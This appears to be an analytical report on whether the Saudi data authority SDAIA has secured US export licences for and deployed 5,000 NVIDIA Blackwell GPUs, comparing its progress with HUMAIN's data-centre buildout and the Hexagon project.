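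There seems to be no public report of a licence for SDAIA. The confidentiality rule restricts the US government but doesn't stop a buyer or seller from announcing a licence, so the silence of SDAIA and NVIDIA is more informative than the government's. SDAIA had told the press in 2024 how much access to NVIDIA's chips would mean, and it publicises much smaller agreements. It could have agreed to keep a licence quiet, perhaps for security reasons, but it seems more likely that there is no licence.

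SDAIA could also use Blackwell GPUs that belong to someone else. BIS has held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The November 2026 rule narrows this position, mainly for customers from China and other embargoed countries, which do not include Saudi Arabia. So SDAIA would probably need no licence of its own to rent time on HUMAIN's GPUs, if HUMAIN's licence allowed it. This route is quite plausible because HUMAIN already serves at least one ministry and runs ALLaM.

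HUMAIN may not have 5,000 GPUs to spare, however. Its first phase calls for 18,000, and in October 2026 it announced plans with NVIDIA for about 27,000, according to Hancock. If the 27,000 are in addition to the first 18,000, HUMAIN needs about 45,000 GPUs, more than the 35,000 that Commerce approved in 2025. It would then need further licences before it could set aside a large block for SDAIA.

A US cloud company could host the GPUs instead. The GPUs would still need a licence to enter Saudi Arabia, but the company or its supplier would deal with BIS, and US officials might trust an American operator more than a Saudi authority. SDAIA could avoid the need for this licence by renting GPUs in the UAE, where Amazon and other US companies no longer need one. But its data would then be in another country, which would defeat much of the purpose of a sovereign AI factory.

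Renting GPUs would give SDAIA computing power, but it would not clearly fulfil the deal. If 5,000 GPUs in a Saudi building were reserved for SDAIA, that could reasonably count as deployment even if HUMAIN owned them. Ordinary cloud time on a cluster that HUMAIN had already promised to build would not count, because the same GPUs would then be counted towards two announcements.

The simplest explanation is that SDAIA has no approval yet. BIS might be reviewing an application or negotiating conditions, or nobody may have applied. Outsiders cannot tell which, because applications are confidential whether pending or granted. An outright refusal seems less likely. Commerce approved seven times as many GPUs for HUMAIN, which also belongs to the Saudi state, so it could hardly refuse SDAIA because of Saudi Arabia's general ties with China. It would need an objection to SDAIA itself, such as poor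 security or its planned uses for the chips.

### The dispute over selling to the Gulf

The main objection to these exports is that they could help China. Semafor reported that US officials feared in 2024 that Saudi Arabia's ties with Beijing would let AI secrets leak to China or give Chinese users access to the chips. China is the kingdom's largest trading partner, and Chinese arms exports to the kingdom rose by nearly 400 per cent between 2016 and 2020 compared with the previous five years, according to the CNBC article that Newsio carries. Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the main rival to NVIDIA's chips in China, exhibited at Saudi Arabia's AI summit in 2024, as did Alibaba.

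The severity of the risk depends on what might leak. Smuggling would be fairly easy to detect at SDAIA, because an inspector could count the servers. Remote use is harder to police, because a Chinese company can rent computing through a subsidiary or an intermediary. BIS now expects data centres to check for indirect Chinese ownership among their customers, but it relies on operators to do this honestly. Know-how is even harder to control. Reed Albergotti argued in Semafor that the US would have to accept its intellectual property leaking to a country that wants to depend less on foreigners, and that it had made this mistake with China.

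State control is a separate worry, and it applies more to SDAIA than to HUMAIN because SDAIA has identity records and camera systems. The security and reporting conditions that Commerce has described for HUMAIN would help keep the chips from reaching China, but the public description includes no limits on what a government may do with the chips to its own residents. A government authority does not have hidden shareholders, however, which removes a common difficulty in checking a buyer.

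Supporters of the exports reply that Gulf states will build data centres anyway, and that Washington has more influence over a customer than over a country it has turned away. Commerce justified the 2025 approvals as promoting "American AI dominance". There is some evidence that the prospect of NVIDIA chips gave Washington influence. Semafor's sources said in 2024 that the Saudi government had limited its dealings with Chinese companies to satisfy Washington, while keeping the option of turning to China if the US refused to supply chips. But that option also gave Riyadh a bargaining tool, and its value depends on whether Chinese suppliers could deliver enough good chips.

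The arguments for and against a licence are both weaker for SDAIA's 5,000 GPUs than for HUMAIN's hundreds of thousands. SDAIA's cluster would be too small to train a leading model of 2026 in a reasonable time, so a leak would do limited damage, and the US would lose little influence if it lost the order.

The politics of getting a licence became less favourable in November 2026, when Jensen Huang's departure from NVIDIA gave members of Congress a new opportunity to press for tighter chip controls. Hancock reports that they want to add several bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence policy act. The executive branch still decides on licences, which limits what Congress can do directly. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Hancock that he expected NVIDIA to honour its existing Gulf contracts, with more checks on how buyers use the chips. That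 is reassuring for HUMAIN, but SDAIA may not have a contract with NVIDIA.

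## What has been built since

Even with an export licence, SDAIA still has to order the GPUs, take delivery, find a building with enough power, install them and put them to use. As of December 2026, there is no public confirmation that it has completed any of this, although it has an older computing site in Riyadh and has begun building a far larger one.

| Stage | Evidence that would show it is complete | Public evidence for SDAIA |
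|---|---|---|
| Order | A contract with a supplier, GPU model and quantity | None, only general agreements with other suppliers |
| Delivery | A notice from SDAIA, NVIDIA or a server maker | None |
| Site and power | A named building with 11 to 15 megawatts available | An existing site, spare power unknown |
| Installation | An acceptance test or benchmark result | None |
| Use | Named users, services or models | None |

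Evidence of a later stage would also show that the earlier ones had happened. For example, if a ministry described a service running on SDAIA's own Blackwell GPUs, that would show SDAIA had bought them, even without the purchase contract.

### The order

SDAIA signed agreements with 13 US companies in May and November 2025, and NVIDIA was not one of them. As publicly described, none of the agreements is an order for GPU servers.

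The six memoranda of May 2025, including AMD's, were mostly exploratory. Rackspace's included a possible regional centre of excellence and virtual university, according to EnterpriseAM's *Saudi, US sign another round of agreements*. Three of the other partners, Pure Storage, DataDirect Networks and WEKA, sell data storage. A large GPU cluster needs fast storage, so SDAIA may have been preparing for one, but the same storage would work with AMD's chips as well as NVIDIA's.

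Supermicro's agreement comes closest to an order among the seven signed in Washington in November 2025. It covers "server solutions", data centre design, events, training and e-learning, according to the Saudi Press Agency text in Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Inks Seven Strategic AI Agreements with US Tech Giants*. Dell's covers infrastructure development and knowledge transfer. Both companies sell NVIDIA GPU servers, but neither description includes a GPU, a quantity or a price. Cisco agreed to work on data centres for AI. SambaNova makes its own AI chips, but its agreement covers events, training camps and awareness campaigns.

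Supermicro's agreement with SDAIA is much less specific than its deal with DataVolt, a Saudi data centre company. In May 2025, Supermicro agreed to supply DataVolt with GPU systems and server racks in a multi-year partnership worth $20 billion, EnterpriseAM reported. The SDAIA agreement has no published value. It could still lead to an order, but Supermicro would then sell the servers, and NVIDIA might never sign anything with SDAIA.

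### Delivery

HUMAIN announced its first shipment of NVIDIA GPUs in December 2025, about six weeks after the US government authorised its purchases. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, posted the news on LinkedIn, according to *HUMAIN receives first shipment of NVIDIA AI GPUs* (Ismail, 2025). The article doesn't give the number of GPUs, so it doesn't show how much of the order had arrived.

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) gave far more detail about its own chips. KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025) describes 2,800 GH200s, which combine NVIDIA's Grace processor with a GPU from the generation before Blackwell. KAUST took ownership of them from the server maker HPE in October 2025 and said it had complied with the conditions of a BIS export licence.

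SDAIA's silence is more significant because KAUST disclosed its own delivery. KAUST also needed a US licence, and its order was a little over half the size of SDAIA's, yet it published the number of chips, the supplier, the month of the handover and the fact that it had a licence. So BIS's conditions don't generally stop a Saudi buyer from announcing a delivery. A university has more reason to advertise its computers than an authority that holds identity records, but SDAIA publicised its plans for this cluster in 2024.

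Web searches in English and Arabic turned up no public confirmation that SDAIA had received, installed or launched any Blackwell GPUs. Some may still have been delivered. SDAIA announces some news on X and LinkedIn, where a web search can easily miss a short post, and it might keep a delivery quiet for security reasons.

There is also some indirect evidence that SDAIA had not received the GPUs. In July 2026 the Saudi Ministry of Commerce announced that it was the first government entity in the kingdom to adopt NVIDIA's B300 platform, which it uses through HUMAIN (Gad, 2026, *Saudi Commerce becomes first government entity to deploy NVIDIA B300 platform*). If the ministry was right, SDAIA was not running B300s at the time. But SDAIA could have had B200s, or B300s that it had not yet installed, and the ministry may not have checked with every other part of the government.

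### The site, and what Hexagon is for

The only published location for the GPUs is SDAIA's existing supercomputing site in Riyadh. *Saudi Arabia and Nvidia plan a 5,000-GPU platform* (2024), from the Middle East business publication MEED, reported that the project would expand the computing infrastructure there. The report came out more than a year before work on Hexagon began, and SDAIA may have changed its plans since. SDAIA has not published how much spare power the older site has.

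SDAIA laid the foundation stone of the Hexagon data centre on 1 January 2026. The centre is to have a capacity of 480 megawatts and occupy a site of 30 million square feet (about 2.8 square kilometres), according to Saudi Gazette's *Foundation stone laid for Hexagon, world's largest government data center, in Riyadh* (2026). Its design has a Tier IV rating, the highest from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. The target is 99.995% availability, or about 26 minutes of downtime a year.

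Most of Hexagon's announced work is ordinary government computing, such as databases and online forms, which needs reliable servers but few GPUs. SDAIA wrote on LinkedIn that Hexagon will host more than 290 government systems (w.media, *SDAIA lays foundation stone for 480MW Hexagon government data center in Riyadh*, 2026). It will also support DEEM, a government cloud that combines data from 193 public bodies (Middle East AI News, *Saudi now building world's largest government data centre*, 2026).

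Hexagon could also hold AI hardware. The trade magazine OGN (2026) lists computing capacity for AI development among Hexagon's purposes and direct liquid cooling among its features. Some Blackwell systems, including racks of GB300s, need liquid cooling because they produce too much heat for air cooling alone. But no available source places SDAIA's 5,000 GPUs in Hexagon.

The building is also not due for completion until December 2029, according to MEED Projects' *SDAIA* (2026), an entry in MEED's construction database that values the whole project at $2.7 billion. A separate entry covers the first phase, a $267 million contract from October 2025 with the same completion date. The main contractor is AB Tech, part of the Albawani group, which the Public Investment Fund backs.

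MEED Projects also gives the whole project a "net value" of $2,433 million, which is exactly the $2.7 billion minus the first phase. Only about a tenth of the work therefore seems to have been under contract in January 2026. OGN instead lists the full $2.7 billion as the contract value and expects completion in the first quarter of 2029. It reported that construction was proceeding in April 2026 and mentioned no delay.

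Neither price is likely to include the GPUs, so finishing Hexagon would only show that SDAIA had somewhere to put them. MEED's list of works includes the data centre, offices, a cafeteria and car parks, but no servers. Filling 480 megawatts would take at least 160,000 Blackwells, and the chips alone would cost more than $4.5 billion at the price used earlier for SDAIA's order.

Some outlets reported that Hexagon was already open. TechFinitive's *‘World’s largest government data centre’ goes live in Saudi Arabia* describes an "opening", but later says what the data centre will be. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia enters global race for hyperscale data centers* (2026) uses the word "launch", a day after the newspaper reported the laying of the foundation stone. It also describes the certifications in the present tense, as if the building were finished, but SDAIA had obtained them for the design.

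### Where the GPUs could go sooner

If SDAIA waited for Hexagon and the building was finished on the date MEED gave, the GPUs would go into use more than four and a half years after NVIDIA announced them. SDAIA could open part of the building early, but the first phase has no earlier completion date. Buying Blackwells in 2026 and storing them until then would make little sense, since newer chips would make them a poor purchase by 2029.

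The obvious alternative is SDAIA's older site, and another is renting space in a commercial data centre. According to the Saudi communications ministry's *Saudi Arabia Strengthens Its Global Position in Artificial Intelligence* (MCIT, 2026), the kingdom has more than 60 data centres, with over 440 megawatts in operation in 2025. SDAIA's cluster would need about 3% of that capacity. Many of these buildings will be full or unable to cool dense GPU servers, but B200 servers come in air-cooled versions, which are easier to fit into an existing building than liquid-cooled racks.

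SDAIA also plans more data centres of its own. Arab News' *Foundation stone laid for Saudi govt data center in Riyadh* (2026) quotes Alghamdi as saying that they will follow Hexagon, so they are unlikely to be ready before it. But a cluster this small should not need a new building. If SDAIA still has no GPUs, it more likely lacks a licence or an order than a site.

### Installation and use

A benchmark result would be good evidence that SDAIA had installed the GPUs, because the cluster has to work as a single machine to produce that result. KAUST's supercomputer, Shaheen III, ranked 18th in the world in November 2025 on the TOP500 list, which ranks machines by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic. If SDAIA's 5,000 GPUs were B200s, they would have about the same rated 64-bit speed as KAUST's 2,800 GPUs, so SDAIA could expect a similar ranking.

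With B300s, the cluster would rank far lower because they are much slower in 64-bit arithmetic, even if it worked well for AI. SDAIA would then have little reason to enter it. Entry is also voluntary, so absence from the list is weak evidence that a cluster doesn't exist.

Research papers could also show that SDAIA is using Blackwells. The team that developed ALLaM reported how many A100s it had used, and a later SDAIA paper might do the same for Blackwells. Statements from ministries or universities would be better evidence of regular use, if they specified whose GPUs the institutions were using. A new feature in one of SDAIA's existing apps wouldn't be enough, because SDAIA could run it on older GPUs or rented computing power.

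### How far HUMAIN has got

HUMAIN has provided public evidence of delivery, installation and use. Around the start of September 2026, it launched the B300 cloud that the Ministry of Commerce uses and plans to expand it to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027, according to Middle East AI News.

The expansion HUMAIN announced in October 2026 totals up to 84 megawatts. HUMAIN planned to start deploying 14 megawatts of B300s in the fourth quarter of 2026 and 70 megawatts of Vera Rubins in 2027. Of the Vera Rubin capacity, 50 megawatts are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The other 20 are for HUMAIN's own cloud, with a target of July or August 2027. Both Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements, as EconoTimes noted.

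Adding the 35 megawatts to the 84 would probably count some capacity twice. The B300s and HUMAIN's own share of the Vera Rubin systems come to 34 megawatts, close to the September target for about the same date. HUMAIN has not explained how its targets fit together.

HUMAIN is also well behind its original schedule. In 2025 Amin expected data centres in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026, each with an initial capacity of up to 100 megawatts, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips*. In October 2026 HUMAIN was still seeking a builder for Al-Saad, a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh estimated to cost $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Al-Saad may not be the Riyadh site Amin meant, but a target of 35 megawatts for mid-2027 is far below his earlier figures.

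HUMAIN publicly launched its Blackwell cloud eight months after its first NVIDIA shipment, even though Amin had wanted the new hardware online within days. If SDAIA received GPUs in mid-2026, it might well have nothing to launch yet. But HUMAIN announced its first shipment long before it had a service to sell, and SDAIA has not announced any shipment.

### Telling HUMAIN's chips from SDAIA's

When a report of NVIDIA chips in Saudi Arabia doesn't name the buyer, other details can help.

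| Detail in the report | Suggests HUMAIN | Suggests SDAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Person announcing it | Tareq Amin | Abdullah Alghamdi |
| Number of NVIDIA GPUs | 18,000, 27,000, 35,000 or 600,000 | 5,000 |
| Hardware | GB300, B300 or Vera Rubin | DGX SuperPOD |
| Site | Al-Saad or Dammam | Hexagon or SDAIA's older Riyadh site |

The hardware is the weakest of these clues, because SDAIA could buy B300s or GB300s too. A government customer is not a reliable clue either, since the Ministry of Commerce uses HUMAIN's GPUs. A report can be ruled out, though, if another company made the chips. AMD (2026) announced in August that its MI355X GPUs were running in Saudi Arabia, but they don't count towards SDAIA's 5,000 because they are not Blackwells and they belong to a HUMAIN project.

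The 14-megawatt part of HUMAIN's expansion is the most likely to be confused with SDAIA's 5,000 GPUs. It consists of a similar number, about 6,000 B300s, which are also Blackwell GPUs and may well be used by government bodies. If a report in early 2027 describes several thousand new Blackwells serving Saudi ministries without naming the owner, they will probably be HUMAIN's.
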